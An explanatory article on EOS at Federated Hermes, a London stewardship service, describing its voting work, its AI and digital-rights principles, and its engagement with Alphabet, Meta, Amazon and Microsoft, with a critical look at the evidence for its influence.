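# EOS at Federated Hermes and investor pressure on technology companies over AI

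## What EOS is and how it acts for investors

EOS at Federated Hermes is a London-based stewardship service, which means that pension funds and other large investors hire it to use their rights and access to influence how companies are run. EOS talks to directors and managers in private and handles its clients' votes at company meetings, but it manages no money. Since about 2018 it has pressed technology companies, especially Alphabet and Meta, to make their boards accountable for how they build and use artificial intelligence (AI).

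### Owners, clients and size

The firm behind EOS began in September 1983 as the manager of the pension funds of British Telecommunications (BT) and the Post Office. According to EOS at Federated Hermes' *Policy & Context Disclosure* (2026), the firm formed a team in 1996 to deal with companies on corporate governance, the rules and habits that guide how a board directs a company and answers to its owners. EOS followed in 2004, after pension funds asked for help becoming more active owners. In 2018 the American manager Federated Investors bought 60% of the London firm, then called Hermes, and both took the name Federated Hermes in 2020. Since September 2021 the American parent, Federated Hermes, Inc., has owned all of Federated Hermes Limited in London, which owns all of EOS.

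EOS works for its owners as well as for outside clients, which creates conflicts of interest. It may have to press a company whose pension fund is a client. In 2025, a company whose chief executive sat on the board of Federated Hermes, Inc. faced a proxy contest, in which dissident shareholders put up their own candidates for the board. EOS referred the case for independent oversight, notified its clients, and carried out votes for the dissidents.

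In its April 2026 disclosure, EOS puts the holdings it represents at approximately $2.4tn in one place and over $2.3tn in another, both as of 31 December 2025. Its parent, Federated Hermes, gives $2.3tn in its *Policy and Context Disclosure* (2026). Both firms give £1.8tn in sterling, so the difference is probably rounding. The total passed $1tn in 2020 and $2tn in 2025.

Most of EOS's clients are in Europe, and most are pension plans. Continental Europe makes up 43% of the client base, the United Kingdom 27%, Australia 15%, the United States 8%, Canada 4% and Japan 3%. Pension plans that serve a whole sector make up 46% and company pension plans 15%. Sovereign wealth funds, foundations, endowments, charities and insurers together make up another 15%, asset managers 11%, wealth managers 10% and investment consultants 3%. By contrast, 43.9% of the companies EOS dealt with in the second quarter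 of 2026 were in North America, according to EOS at Federated Hermes' *Public Engagement Report* (2026). Staff in Pittsburgh cover that region.

The industry calls the $2.4tn assets under advice. A fund manager that dislikes the way a company behaves can sell the shares, but EOS cannot, because it only advises on the shares and its clients own them. It also cannot vote the whole sum, because the total includes corporate bonds and money market holdings, which carry no vote on directors or shareholder proposals. Many clients, but not all, take the voting service, and those that do keep full discretion over the final vote, as EOS states in its compliance statement for the voting industry's code, EOS at Federated Hermes' *Best Practice Principles for Providers of Shareholder Voting Research & Analysis* (2025). Under Federated Hermes' *Global Voting Policy & Guidelines* (2026), the parent firm's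 investment arm also hires EOS to carry out votes and may depart from its own standing instructions at any time.

EOS says the total gives it "significant leverage" with companies. That may be true, but the leverage depends on persuasion. Boards listen because the investors EOS represents might act on what it tells them, and each investor decides for itself whether to do so.

### From client survey to escalation

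The core of the service is engagement, which is private, goal-directed dialogue between investors, or their agent, and a company's directors and managers. To plan this work, EOS surveys its clients every year, meets them as a group about twice a year, and takes guidance from a Client Advisory Board. It combines their input with a scan of wider risks to write a three-year Engagement Plan, which it updates annually.

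EOS's plan for 2026 to 2028 has twelve themes. "Digital rights and AI" is a sub-theme of human and labour rights. EOS uses "digital rights" to mean human rights as they apply to digital products and services. It had already set out its expectations on AI in a 2019 paper and in later principles. EOS also plans to do more on three fast-moving topics: AI, geopolitics and the climate transition. Leon Kamhi, who heads EOS, argues in *Meeting the stewardship goals of universal owners* (2026) that investors should take up AI with policymakers and industry associations as well as companies.

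EOS's clients hold shares and debt in more than 25,000 companies, far too many to talk to, so EOS picks a core group of about 300 for sustained work. It weighs the size of the clients' holdings, how much the issue could matter financially, and whether dialogue has a realistic chance of success. It turns to other companies in response to a vote, a client's request or a scandal. According to EOS at Federated Hermes' *Activities & Outcomes Report 2025* (2026), it dealt with 859 companies in 2025. It engaged with those in the core group five times each on average, and at 73 of them it reached the chief executive or the chair.

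For each company EOS sets objectives, each a specific change it wants to see, and tracks them through four milestones, a system it has used since 2009:

1. EOS has raised its concern with the company at the appropriate level.
2. The company acknowledges the issue as a serious investor concern that deserves a response.
3. The company develops a credible strategy to meet the objective, or sets stretching targets.
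4. The company carries out the strategy or other measures that address the concern.

For example, EOS first discussed AI with senior leaders of the Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce (CIBC) in 2020, aiming to get the bank to publish principles for trustworthy AI. The bank presented an early version to investors in 2021. EOS then emailed to ask whether it would finish and publish them, and in 2023 raised the risk of bias in algorithms and the data behind them. According to EOS at Federated Hermes, the bank later said that it would cover the principles in its published reports. It published them in 2024, about four years after the first discussion, and in 2025 signed the Canadian government's voluntary code on generative AI.

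EOS engaged on 1,361 objectives in 2025. It counted 711 that advanced by at least one milestone and 169 that it completed. The second figure is more informative, since a company can reach the first milestone just by hearing the concern. Forty of the completed objectives were social, a category that includes digital rights and AI among many other topics. EOS sends its case studies to the companies for a fact-check, but EOS decides when a company has reached a milestone. The milestones also record only what a company did, and not its reasons.

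EOS drops an objective when the company does not respond or disagrees and the likely gain no longer justifies the effort, when the issue no longer matters, or when the objective needs restating as a new one. It usually does not name the company in such cases. In one published case study, EOS had asked a company since 2018 to set a minimum shareholding for its chief executive, widen its powers to reclaim bonuses and limit executives' use of their shares as loan collateral. The company considered the shareholding rule and the collateral limits unnecessary, and its policy on reclaiming bonuses still did not mention reputational harm. EOS then gave up the objective. The case study does not name the company, but its footnotes cite Amazon's 2025 proxy statement.

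When dialogue with a company stalls, EOS can escalate the pressure before giving up. It starts with monitoring and confidential meetings, then moves to site visits and presentations to the board, and then to joint work with other investors and public statements. Its strongest measures are voting against management and filing a shareholder proposal. EOS prefers private methods, arguing that they build trust and produce franker discussion, and it normally warns a company before speaking at its annual meeting. The drawback is that outsiders see little of the work, and much of what they do see comes from EOS's own reports.

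### Votes, and who has how many

Shareholders vote at a company's annual meeting on matters such as the election of directors, executive pay and the choice of auditor. They can also submit their own requests for a vote, called shareholder proposals. Proposals on AI typically ask the company to publish a report on some risk. In the United States, shareholder proposals are usually not binding, so a board may lawfully ignore even one that wins a majority.

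Rule 14a-8, a US securities rule, requires companies to print qualifying shareholder proposals in their own voting papers. This lets a small investor put a proposal to all the other shareholders without paying to send out separate papers. The rule also lists when a company may leave a proposal out. There is now a plan to abolish the rule.

Dual-class shares give founders or other insiders more votes per share than other shareholders. Alphabet and Meta both have share structures of this kind. If a founder owns 10% of a company's shares, and each of those shares carries ten votes while all others carry one, the founder has 100 of every 190 votes, or about 53%, and can block any proposal. Investors therefore often look at the independent votes, those cast by shareholders other than the controlling insiders.

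Large investors have thousands of company meetings to vote at each year, so they write a vote policy, a set of rules for how to vote their shares, and pay someone to apply it. EOS uses Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), a firm that researches company meetings for investors, to help apply these policies. According to EOS's description of the process in June 2025, ISS examined each agenda and applied either EOS's guidelines or the client's own to produce a vote for each item. EOS staff then reviewed every item by hand for companies on a watchlist, which included the 300 or so in the engagement programme and others of special interest or with large client holdings. For other companies, the ISS result generally stood unless the guidelines marked an item for referral, in which case an EOS specialist decided the vote.

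EOS's reliance on ISS is easy to understand given its workload. In 2024 it covered 143,075 items at 14,701 meetings. In March 2025 it had 30 full-time engagement staff and four people in voting support, so if they had split the items evenly, each would have had more than 4,000 to read. Staff focus their judgement on the watchlist, which covers most of the voting clients' assets by value.

EOS sells the voting service only as an addition to engagement. Beyond what ISS offers, the service mainly provides what EOS staff have learned from talking to the company. They may, for instance, support a director they would otherwise oppose under the guidelines, because the board has responded well in private. In 2025 the service covered 131,979 items at 13,516 meetings, and the votes went against management on at least one item at 63% of those meetings.

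### From recommendations to clients' own policies

Around the turn of 2026, EOS changed how it describes its role in voting. EOS at Federated Hermes' *Voting Report* to HESTA, an Australian pension fund, for the last quarter of 2025 opens with "we made voting recommendations" and covers 557 meetings. The *Voting Report* (2026) for the next quarter uses the phrase "we implemented your vote policy" and covers 520 meetings. Reports to two British clients fit the same pattern. The Mineworkers' Pension Scheme's *Voting Report* for the end of 2025 has the old wording, and the Pension Protection Fund's *Voting Report* (2026) for the first quarter has the new wording.

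EOS's wording has shifted responsibility for votes towards its clients. EOS at Federated Hermes' *Regional Vote Guidelines* (2025), issued that April, reserved EOS's right "to use its discretion when recommending votes" and to recommend whatever it believed would best serve its clients' long-term interests. By July 2026, EOS was stressing that each client adopts a policy reflecting its own beliefs and "acts independently when exercising their voting rights".

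That emphasis on independence is the closest EOS's 2026 reports come to giving a reason for the switch, though it describes the new arrangement more than it explains the change. It is consistent with EOS's repeated caution in the April 2026 disclosure that any collaboration among clients must follow the rules on antitrust and acting in concert. A service that advises many large owners how to vote looks more like coordination than one that carries out each owner's instructions. EOS does not make this connection in the disclosure, so it remains an inference.

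It is doubtful that much changed in practice. EOS still writes the global voting guidelines that its voting clients adopt as their policy, applies them in light of its talks with companies, and makes exceptions. Clients could already choose their own policy before the change, and could always overrule EOS. The share of meetings with votes against management was also nearly the same, at 68% in the first half of 2026 and 67% in the first half of 2025. EOS's wording is inconsistent too, as its service page, *EOS Stewardship*, still listed "making voting recommendations" in August 2026.

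Through 2025, EOS recommended supporting or opposing a proposal. Since then, it has reported what its clients' policies "indicated". For votes on AI, this mainly changes who is responsible for them, although in the 2026 season EOS evaluated AI proposals against its own Digital Governance Principles.

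## What EOS asks of companies on AI

EOS's early papers on AI focused on personal data and biased algorithms. Its latest, from April 2025, also covers lobbying, children, data centres and jobs. EOS asks boards to take responsibility for AI but lets companies write most of the detailed rules themselves.

### The 2019 paper

EOS began talking to companies about data privacy and AI in April 2018. A year later, Chow, Frame and colleagues (2019), in *Investors' Expectations on Responsible Artificial Intelligence and Data Governance*, gave investors a framework for such talks. The authors were Christine Chow, Katherine Frame, Sonya Likhtman, Nicholas Spooner and Janet Wong. Mark Lewis, a partner at the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (BCLP), wrote the legal section. The paper has six principles:

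- Trust: companies should teach users their data rights and give them a free choice over the use of their data.
- Transparency: they should disclose how they track people, and tell users when they are using their data to score or screen them.
- Action: they should make all reasonable efforts to avoid unintended effects, such as bias that leads to discrimination.
- Integrity: they should not manipulate users or encourage addiction to shopping, games or devices.
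- Accountability: they should settle who answers for AI, inside the company and among its suppliers, and build systems that auditors can examine.
- Safety: they should put human safety ahead of revenue and profit, especially in services such as water, electricity, healthcare and transport.

The paper adds two strands of questions for deeper conversations. Lewis's strand covers five legal and financial risks. Regulatory risk includes breaking current laws and failing to prepare for coming ones. Counterparty risk comes from suppliers, such as a data broker that obtained its data unlawfully. Cyber risk covers data theft and the fines that can follow. "Exploitation" risk means that a company may lose the use of AI it has paid for because it never secured the intellectual property. Operational risk comes mostly from weak contracts, which can leave a company paying for a system that does not work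 as promised, or uninsured when it fails. Lewis considered only businesses based or operating in the UK, with some reference to EU law, although the companies EOS has pressed hardest are American.

The other strand is for talks with technical staff. Its questions cover bias in a system's inputs, process and outcomes, then explainability and oversight. The paper's credit-scoring example, drawn from a 2016 article by Hurley and Adebayo, illustrates them. US federal law bars lenders from directly considering race, but a lender might still give a learning algorithm each applicant's zip code. Because many American neighbourhoods are segregated, the zip code can act as a proxy for ethnicity, and two applicants with the same income and repayment record may get different scores.

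On inputs, EOS would ask where the lender got its data, who owns the data and why the lender chose it. On process, it would ask what the algorithm is meant to achieve, such as fewer defaults, and how the modellers test it for bias. The modellers must know their model's biases but need not prove that it has none. Chow and colleagues thought some bias was unavoidable, and warned that more complicated controls could add more and blur responsibility for the results.

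They separated what a system produces, its output, from what happens as a result, its outcome. For a lender, the output is a recommendation to lend or refuse, and the outcome may be unfair lending to an ethnic group. A model could predict defaults well and still have that outcome, so testing its accuracy would miss the problem. An appendix for technology companies suggests instead comparing error rates between groups and making reasonable efforts to narrow the gaps. Explainability requires the lender to break the decision into understandable steps, and oversight requires its board to make sure someone answers for the result.

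These are good questions, but they do not determine whether the lender should drop the zip code, and the framework sets no limit on how far error rates may differ. It also rests on the view that companies generally do not set out to cause harm, so that harm comes mainly from unintended bias. That view fits credit scoring better than social media, where a product can cause harm while working as designed. The integrity principle partly addresses such harm.

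### Scores, rights and a confusion over dates

In December 2019 EOS's parent, then called Hermes, published a second paper with BCLP, the insurance broker Marsh and the consultancy Oliver Wyman. It covers asset management, banking and insurance. Oliver Wyman's *Artificial Intelligence Applications In Financial Services*, a summary of the paper, includes the case of a British insurer that planned to set first-time car owners' premiums by analysing their social media posts. The insurer abandoned the plan in November 2016, and the social media company said the plan breached its privacy policy. The paper suggests questions for directors, and Marsh lists several of them, such as where the company uses AI, whether the board oversees that use, and what expertise the board would need to do so.

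Chow argued in public that investors needed expertise too. In Funds Europe's *Fund managers should "address AI issues"* (2019), she urged fund managers to do more with the companies they deal with, and said that many environmental, social and governance analysts who lacked the right know-how found AI difficult. The 2019 paper includes a short course on machine learning for the same reason. It encourages investors to ask specific questions and rejects the idea that AI has to be a "black box" they can't judge. EOS also took its case to the Institute of Business Ethics, a meeting with the OECD in Geneva and a British parliamentary evidence session. By the time it described this work in its awards entry for the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an investor network, it had engaged with 60 companies on AI.

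In August 2020, EOS moved from asking companies questions to scoring them. Federated Hermes' *Trusted AI Assessment* (2020) describes 16 categories for judging a company, grouped into "three lines of defence". The first line covers responsible use of AI in strategy and daily operations (eight categories), the second covers risk, governance and audit (three), and the third covers ethics (five). Banks have long used a model of the same name, but their third line is normally internal audit, which checks the other two independently. EOS's version has no such final check. The document explains the method but does not give any company's score.

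*A brave new world?*, Pelosi and Teverson's article for EOS's third-quarter report of 2023, attributes this model to the 2019 paper, which does not contain it. The article also reverses the order of the model's three parts, putting ethics first and operations third. EOS's 2025 principles repeat the reversed order and can be read as making the same attribution. The error changes little of substance, since the three parts are the same, but readers looking for the model will find it in the 2020 document.

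*EOS Digital Rights Principles* (2022) placed AI within a wider framework of human rights. Governance of AI is one of its thirteen expectations, and others cover children, censorship, content moderation, facial recognition and users' consent. EOS was also more critical of the companies' motives than in 2019, suggesting that harmful content may spread because their revenue rises with clicks, likes and shares.

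Some of the 2022 demands are unusually precise because EOS borrowed them. It followed Ranking Digital Rights, which ranks companies on their published policies, in demanding that companies disclose what they use algorithms for, what the algorithms optimise and which variables they use. The demand that companies publish their systems' accuracy, as measured by a recognised scientific institution, came from an investor statement on facial recognition.

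Nick Pelosi, who led EOS's work on digital rights, and Ross Teverson, who covered technology, expanded EOS's requests of companies after the release of ChatGPT. Their 2023 article cited a McKinsey estimate that new technology could displace 15% of the world's workers by 2030. They acknowledged the optimists' argument that higher productivity would make up for lost jobs, but wanted companies to show how they would manage the change. They also wanted companies to support regulation that reduces harm to society and to set clear limits on their own technology. EOS raised all three subjects again in 2025.

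### What boards should do under the 2025 principles

The current standard is Federated Hermes' *Governance Principles*, which EOS calls its Digital Governance Principles. EOS presents good governance as a way to protect profits as well as people. It cites research by the consultancy Bain, which found that companies with a comprehensive, responsible approach to AI earned twice the return on their AI investment. That does not show that responsibility caused the higher return, because well-managed companies may be better both at using AI responsibly and at profiting from it.

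EOS first asks companies for oversight and expertise. It says boards should include directors who understand the technology and its regulation, and should meet regularly with the staff who run it. EOS suggests an ethics committee chaired by a director, independent audits of AI systems, and executive pay tied partly to digital governance. It also says the teams that supervise AI models should include legal and ethical specialists as well as engineers, because a system can be technically possible but illegal, or legal but unethical.

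EOS also asks companies to publish principles on transparency, accountability, fairness, bias and privacy, with examples of how they use AI and how they find and reduce the risks. EOS thinks writing the principles helps a company work out its own approach.

EOS also asks companies to set "no-go areas", uses of technology that they rule out as unethical or too risky. It leaves the choice largely to each company, but says companies should commit never to mislead people into thinking that an AI tool is human, and should require labels on deepfakes. It asks companies only to consider banning facial recognition that tracks people in public in real time.

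EOS wants companies to disclose their lobbying, and expects the disclosures to reassure investors that it matches the company's stated approach to responsible AI. It also wants companies to argue for consistent rules across countries. This is weaker than what Pelosi and Teverson wanted in 2023, because consistent rules can still be lax.

EOS says age limits are not enough to protect children, because young people often use AI without an adult present. It asks companies to make any system that children might use safe by design and to keep testing it after release. It also asks them to report how they enforce protections and what share of revenue comes from underage users. EOS returned to the subject in its *Public Engagement Report Q1 2026* (2026).

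EOS has added demands on data centres since 2022. It asks companies to assess energy use for each model, for their hardware and for the whole firm. One common measure is power usage effectiveness, a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A score of 1.5 means that for every two units of energy the computers use, cooling and other overheads use one more. The score can improve while total consumption rises, so it is a poor guide to a company's overall footprint. EOS also wants detailed figures on water use, including drinking water, and asks developers to avoid sites on carbon-intensive, poorly funded grids.

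Finally, EOS asks companies to report how AI affects employment, wages and working conditions, including the number of jobs it displaces. It also asks them to give workers notice or priority for other posts, and to provide evidence of retraining. EOS expects companies to "show" rather than "tell" that productivity gains outweigh the losses.

### What an outsider could check

Most of these demands leave some public trace, but the trace often shows only what a company has chosen to report.

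| Demand | What an outsider could check | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight and expertise | Committee charters, directors' backgrounds, pay targets | Whether directors challenge managers |
| Published principles | Whether they exist and what they cover | Whether staff follow them under commercial pressure |
| No-go areas | Whether the company names any, and some visible breaches | Private projects and customers' uses |
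| Lobbying | Company reports, compared with public registers | Informal contacts |
| Child safety | Age rules, enforcement figures, the product itself | The company's own research on harm |
| Energy and water | Published totals and efficiency scores | Use at sites the company leaves out |
| Workforce | Reported job cuts and retraining | How many cuts AI caused |

The demand for published principles is the easiest to meet and probably the least informative. *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice* (Fowler, 2026) reports that nearly half of companies have AI strategies and 71% include ethical principles, but that there is a "massive disconnect" in execution. Investors would learn more from independent audits, but EOS does not ask companies to publish the results.

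Other investors have been more specific on some points. *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), a comparison by the American shareholder advocacy group Majority Action, quotes the British manager Legal & General asking companies to name a director or committee accountable for AI and to educate the board at least once a year. An outsider could check whether a company had done either. EOS asks for "appropriate expertise" and "regular interaction", which are much harder to fail. Railpen, a British pension manager, would consider voting against the responsible director in cases of egregious social harm and inadequate governance. EOS attached no such penalty to its 2025 principles, though it has since used them to judge shareholder proposals.

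Majority Action does not criticise EOS. It calls Federated Hermes "further along the stewardship curve" than some American pension funds, but it describes the work of a fund team that invests in small and mid-sized companies and has its own AI framework. Few outsiders have scrutinised EOS's standards, perhaps because few people who study AI governance look at investors. *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, notes that the field has neglected investors.

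### Extreme risks and the case for discretion

The biggest gap in the 2025 principles concerns the most capable AI systems. EOS mentions artificial general intelligence only once, citing the possibility of it, alongside commercial quantum computing, as a reason to set up strong governance early. It defines the term as AI that surpasses human abilities across a wide range of cognitive tasks. EOS does not ask developers to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. Nor does it ask how they would keep control of a system that acted against their wishes, or what test result would make them delay a release.

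EOS staff knew of these concerns. Pelosi and Teverson wrote in 2023 that Google and OpenAI saw a possible need for global regulation to limit "extreme risks", and cited OpenAI's paper on superintelligence. The 2025 principles cite the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, but only for evidence that AI can find security flaws. EOS recommends using this ability to strengthen companies' defences, though it is also useful to attackers.

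A board could apply EOS's general demands for audits, impact assessments and no-go areas to such dangers, but EOS does not require it to. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, addresses them more directly. It asks for extra controls on AI that could pose particularly severe risks to people or society, and for evaluations of what would happen if a system failed. Investors can evidently raise the subject without becoming technical regulators.

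EOS argues that companies should have discretion because AI's risks vary by industry and change quickly, while regulation is new and differs between countries. A bank worries about biased lending and a hospital about faulty diagnosis, so one detailed rulebook would suit neither. Companies that set their own limits early may also avoid fines and damage to their reputation. Lewis similarly wrote in 2019 that it is hard to assess a technology's risks without knowing its use.

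This is persuasive for the hundreds of companies that buy AI for ordinary business purposes. It is weaker for the few that build the most powerful models, whose systems share many of the same dangers and go to customers in every industry. A strict limit could also hurt these companies' business the most, and EOS's approach leaves them to decide where to set it.

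## Talks with Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, and what changed

EOS began talking to Alphabet, Google's parent company, about AI in April 2018. By the end of 2020, Google had published AI principles and tools for testing AI systems, and Alphabet had given a board committee responsibility for human rights risks. EOS had asked for some of this, but so had Google's employees, campaigners and other shareholders, so it is hard to say how much EOS contributed.

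### Alphabet from 2018 to 2020

EOS describes its talks with Alphabet in a 2020 case study, *Alphabet*. The first talks were about how Google selects what to show people on Search and YouTube, and whether using AI for this could harm human rights. In June 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the company's AI principles, which listed uses Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms.

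EOS lists these principles first in its summary of what changed at Alphabet, though it does not claim outright to have caused them. A staff protest explains them better. In April 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with Google's AI. Some resigned. In early June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, and Pichai published the principles within a week. The limit on weapons addressed the protesters' complaint, whereas EOS had been asking about search results and videos. Two months would also be fast for a response to EOS, since the Canadian bank CIBC took about four years to publish its AI principles.

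In October 2018 EOS visited Google's headquarters and asked its assistant secretary, a senior member of the legal team, to show how the company was applying the principles. EOS pointed out that investors who sign the Principles for Responsible Investment must report on how they apply them, and said Google should do the same. It asked again on an investor call in December. The next month Google published a 30-page white paper on AI governance, which EOS counts as a response to its request.

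The white paper's timing fits better than its content. It covered five areas where Google wanted to work with others: explaining AI decisions, judging fairness, safety, collaboration between people and AI, and legal liability. This makes it closer to a contribution to public policy than to a report on Google's own conduct. Google also had another audience, a European Commission expert group that was drafting ethics guidelines for AI at the time.

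EOS also points to changes YouTube made in early 2019, including clearer warnings to users and a "three-strike" system for freezing accounts that break the rules. YouTube had strong commercial reasons to make them, because large advertisers had suspended their spending in 2017 after their advertisements ran beside extremist videos. EOS notes that it raised its concerns almost a year before the Christchurch mosque shootings of March 2019, which the gunman livestreamed on Facebook. This suggests that EOS saw the problem early, but not that YouTube acted because of EOS.

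Google set up an outside council on AI ethics in March 2019 and dissolved it about ten days later. EOS blames conflicts among the members. More than 2,000 employees had also signed a petition to remove one member, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. EOS then escalated by writing to the chair of Alphabet's board about the management of AI ethics, and asked for the other directors to see the letter before the annual meeting in June.

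Two days before that meeting, Hermes EOS (2019), as the service was then called, published three requests: a board committee on risks to society, an internal system that drew on the ethical views of employees and others, and regular reports on how reviewing disturbing content affected the people who did it. Christine Chow, who led the talks, also wanted the board to consider candidates with experience in statistics, neuroscience and the social sciences. EOS's clients held over $5.7bn of Alphabet's shares, less than 1% of the company.

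Chow raised her concerns about AI governance with the directors and executives at the meeting, which is access that few investors of that size get. Alphabet acknowledged the concerns and pointed to the progress it had made, but made no commitments in its reply.

Google then released more tools for developers, such as Fairness Indicators, which compare a model's errors across groups of people. EOS says such improvements helped to satisfy its request for evidence that Google was applying its principles. But Google had announced one of the tools EOS lists, the What-If Tool, in September 2018, a month before EOS made the request. Google would also have had reason to build such tools without the request, because they attract developers to its software. The tools let developers test models for bias, but they do not show outsiders whether Google has tested its own models.

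EOS's best claim to influence is a change in Alphabet's board oversight. In November 2020 Alphabet turned its audit committee into an audit and compliance committee, whose charter required it to review risks to data privacy, civil rights and human rights. EOS had been asking for better board oversight for more than a year, and had co-led a shareholder proposal on it a few months earlier. EOS described the new charter as "closer to meeting our request".

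It was a partial success at most. In 2019 EOS had asked for a separate committee. The audit committee's mandate already included the social impact of technology, but EOS thought it was too busy with audits to do that job properly. Alphabet nevertheless gave the audit committee more to do. The timing could also be explained by Alphabet's September 2020 settlement of shareholder lawsuits over its handling of sexual misconduct, in which it promised $310m for diversity programmes and changes to its governance. The settlement could also explain another change that EOS credits, Alphabet's promise to consider a more diverse set of board candidates.

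### Google drops its limits

In February 2025 Google rewrote its AI principles and removed the list of uses it would not pursue, which had limited its work on weapons and surveillance. In the new version, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google's executives argued that democracies should lead in developing AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security.

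Two months later EOS published its 2025 principles, in which it asks companies in general to set "no-go areas". Google had set such areas in 2018 and had just abandoned the clearest of them. The reversal also shows a weakness in how EOS measures success. The last of its four milestones is reached when a company carries out a change, and none covers a company that later undoes it.

### Meta's four objectives

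EOS's talks with Meta, then called Facebook, began in 2018 after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of tens of millions of users without their consent. EOS lists its objectives in its case study *Meta Platforms* (October 2023). None of them mentions AI, so the case is mainly evidence about digital rights and the board. The case study does not mark any objective as complete, but it gives enough detail to compare the objectives with what Meta did.

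| Objective | Position in October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Report quarterly on privacy rights | EOS describes no quarterly reports. Meta published its first separate human rights report in 2022. |
| Appoint two new independent directors | EOS counts three in 2020 and a fourth in 2022. |
| Set minimum shareholdings for executives and strong powers to reclaim pay | Meta had disclosed neither. |
| Adopt a sustainable business model | EOS still feared that Meta's reliance on clicks, likes and shares helped to spread harmful content. |

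Only the objective on directors was clearly met, and EOS still doubted that the board was effective, because the dual-class shares remained. At the 2020 annual meeting, EOS had asked how the board could reassure investors that directors were challenging the chief executive enough, but the company did not answer.

On privacy, the US government had far more leverage than EOS. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5bn and ordered it to create an independent privacy committee on its board. It also required the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to certify every quarter that the company was complying with its privacy programme. This was similar to the quarterly reporting EOS had wanted, except that the certifications went to the regulator rather than to investors. The need for independent directors on the new committee may also help explain the appointments of 2020.

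EOS's list of changes at Meta includes promises to investigate apps that had gathered large amounts of data, restrict developers' access and show users which apps could see their information. Zuckerberg announced these steps in March 2018, within days of the first press reports on Cambridge Analytica. EOS began its talks in response to the same scandal, so the talks are unlikely to have led to these promises.

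EOS may have had more influence on Meta's human rights work. It joined a call organised by the ethics council of the Swedish national pension funds and commented on Meta's draft human rights policy. It suggested that the company explain how it chooses what to investigate and how it identifies its most serious human rights issues. EOS found Meta's 2022 report helpful on policies and procedures, but criticised it for not committing the company to obtain users' consent before collecting, keeping or sharing their data and drawing inferences from it. Other investors were also on the call, and Facebook had faced heavy criticism since 2018, when UN investigators examined its role in spreading hatred in Myanmar.

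EOS credits Meta with strengthening its content moderation rules against bullying, coordinated mass harassment and veiled threats. But later, in January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech.

The case study mentions child safety only as future work. EOS wanted Meta to protect children from abuse and uphold the best interests of underage users. EOS still had concerns about human rights at Meta in 2026. EOS at Federated Hermes' *Public Engagement Report Q2 2026* (2026) lists Meta among 15 companies where EOS applied its clients' human rights voting policy in the first half of the year. The policy calls for votes against directors when there is enough evidence that a company has contributed to egregious harm and failed to provide a remedy.

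### Amazon and Microsoft

Amazon is on the same list of 15 companies, but EOS at Federated Hermes does not say which harm led to its inclusion. Microsoft appears in the report's review of the voting season only as one of many companies that received shareholder proposals on human rights in high-risk regions. EOS also says it assesses boards' competence on AI by reviewing committee charters and directors' expertise, but it does not name the companies.

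None of this links EOS to the most visible change at Amazon and Microsoft, their retreat from selling facial recognition to the police. In June 2020, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd, Amazon suspended police use of its system, Rekognition, for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed it. Amazon later extended its ban.

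Other groups had campaigned on the issue for years. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union tested Rekognition and found that it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots. Shareholders then put proposals about the system to Amazon's 2019 annual meeting. EOS included facial recognition in its Digital Rights Principles, but published them in 2022, two years after both companies had acted.

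### What the academic studies measured

Case studies cannot show what a company would have done without EOS. Studies of many companies might provide better evidence. In its April 2026 disclosure, EOS cites two such studies to support its method.

*Talk is not cheap* (Wolff, Jacobey and Coskun, 2017) analysed 936 completed engagements at 520 companies from EOS's database. EOS gave the researchers, from the University of Göttingen, access to the data but no funding. They counted an engagement as successful if the company made the change EOS had proposed, and as unsuccessful if it refused.

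The researchers first used regression to estimate how the chance of success varied, on average, with each factor. Each additional personal meeting was associated with a rise of about 5 percentage points in the chance of progress, for example from 50% to 55%. EOS's disclosure gives the figure as "around 5%", which a reader could take to mean a rise from 50% to only 52.5%. The published summary of the research gives no margin of error.

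They then looked for combinations of conditions that regularly accompanied success. In engagements on corporate governance, most of the successful combinations included contact with the chair. Large voting rights helped but were not essential, since a company's good record on governance could substitute for them. Contact with senior executives alone was not consistently associated with success.

EOS has overstated these findings. Hermes EOS's *Shareholder Engagement and Its Effects on Target Companies* (2020) describes contact with chairs and executives as the most important factor in promoting change. Wolff and colleagues' results were more mixed, especially on social issues, where EOS now places AI. In emerging markets, all of the successful patterns on social issues involved investor relations staff and none involved the chair. In other markets, every successful pattern on these issues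 included many meetings.

The link between meetings and success could also run the other way, because a company that already intends to change has more reason to keep meeting. Bauer, Derwall and Tissen (2022) found in *Private Shareholder Engagements on Material ESG Issues* that, at another manager, Columbia Threadneedle, only 1.45% of engagements with a single contact succeeded, compared with 44.16% of those with several. A second contact is unlikely to make that much difference. More likely, the manager kept talking to companies that responded and gave up on many that did not.

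### A study that probably did not use EOS's data

The disclosure's other citation is *Shareholder Engagement on Environmental, Social, and Governance Performance* (2021), in which Barko, Cremers and Renneboog studied 847 engagements at 660 companies between 2005 and 2014. About 60% of the engagements succeeded. The researchers compared each company with three others in the same industry of similar size, market valuation, profitability and environmental, social and governance (ESG) rating.

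Among companies that started with the lowest ratings, a successful engagement was associated with a 10.6-point rise in rating. Sales growth rose by about 7.6 percentage points after successful engagements, but profitability did not change significantly. In the six months after an engagement ended, the companies' shares beat those of matched peers by 2.7%, adjusted for risk.

That last result is weaker evidence for engagement than it seems. In the detailed results, the 2.7% is the gap between engaged companies and their peers, although the abstract presents it as the gap between successful and unsuccessful engagements. Whether an engagement succeeded made no significant difference to the 2.7%. If shares did about as well when a company refused the investor's request, the change the investor wanted probably did not cause the gain.

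EOS says that the study by Barko and colleagues used its data, but this is probably a mistake. The researchers describe their unnamed source as a European asset manager with more than $250bn under management, whereas EOS manages no money. The types of contact also differ. About half of the contacts in their data were letters and emails, and only about 11% were personal meetings. Hermes EOS reported in 2020 that the vast majority of its team's contacts in another study were personal meetings.

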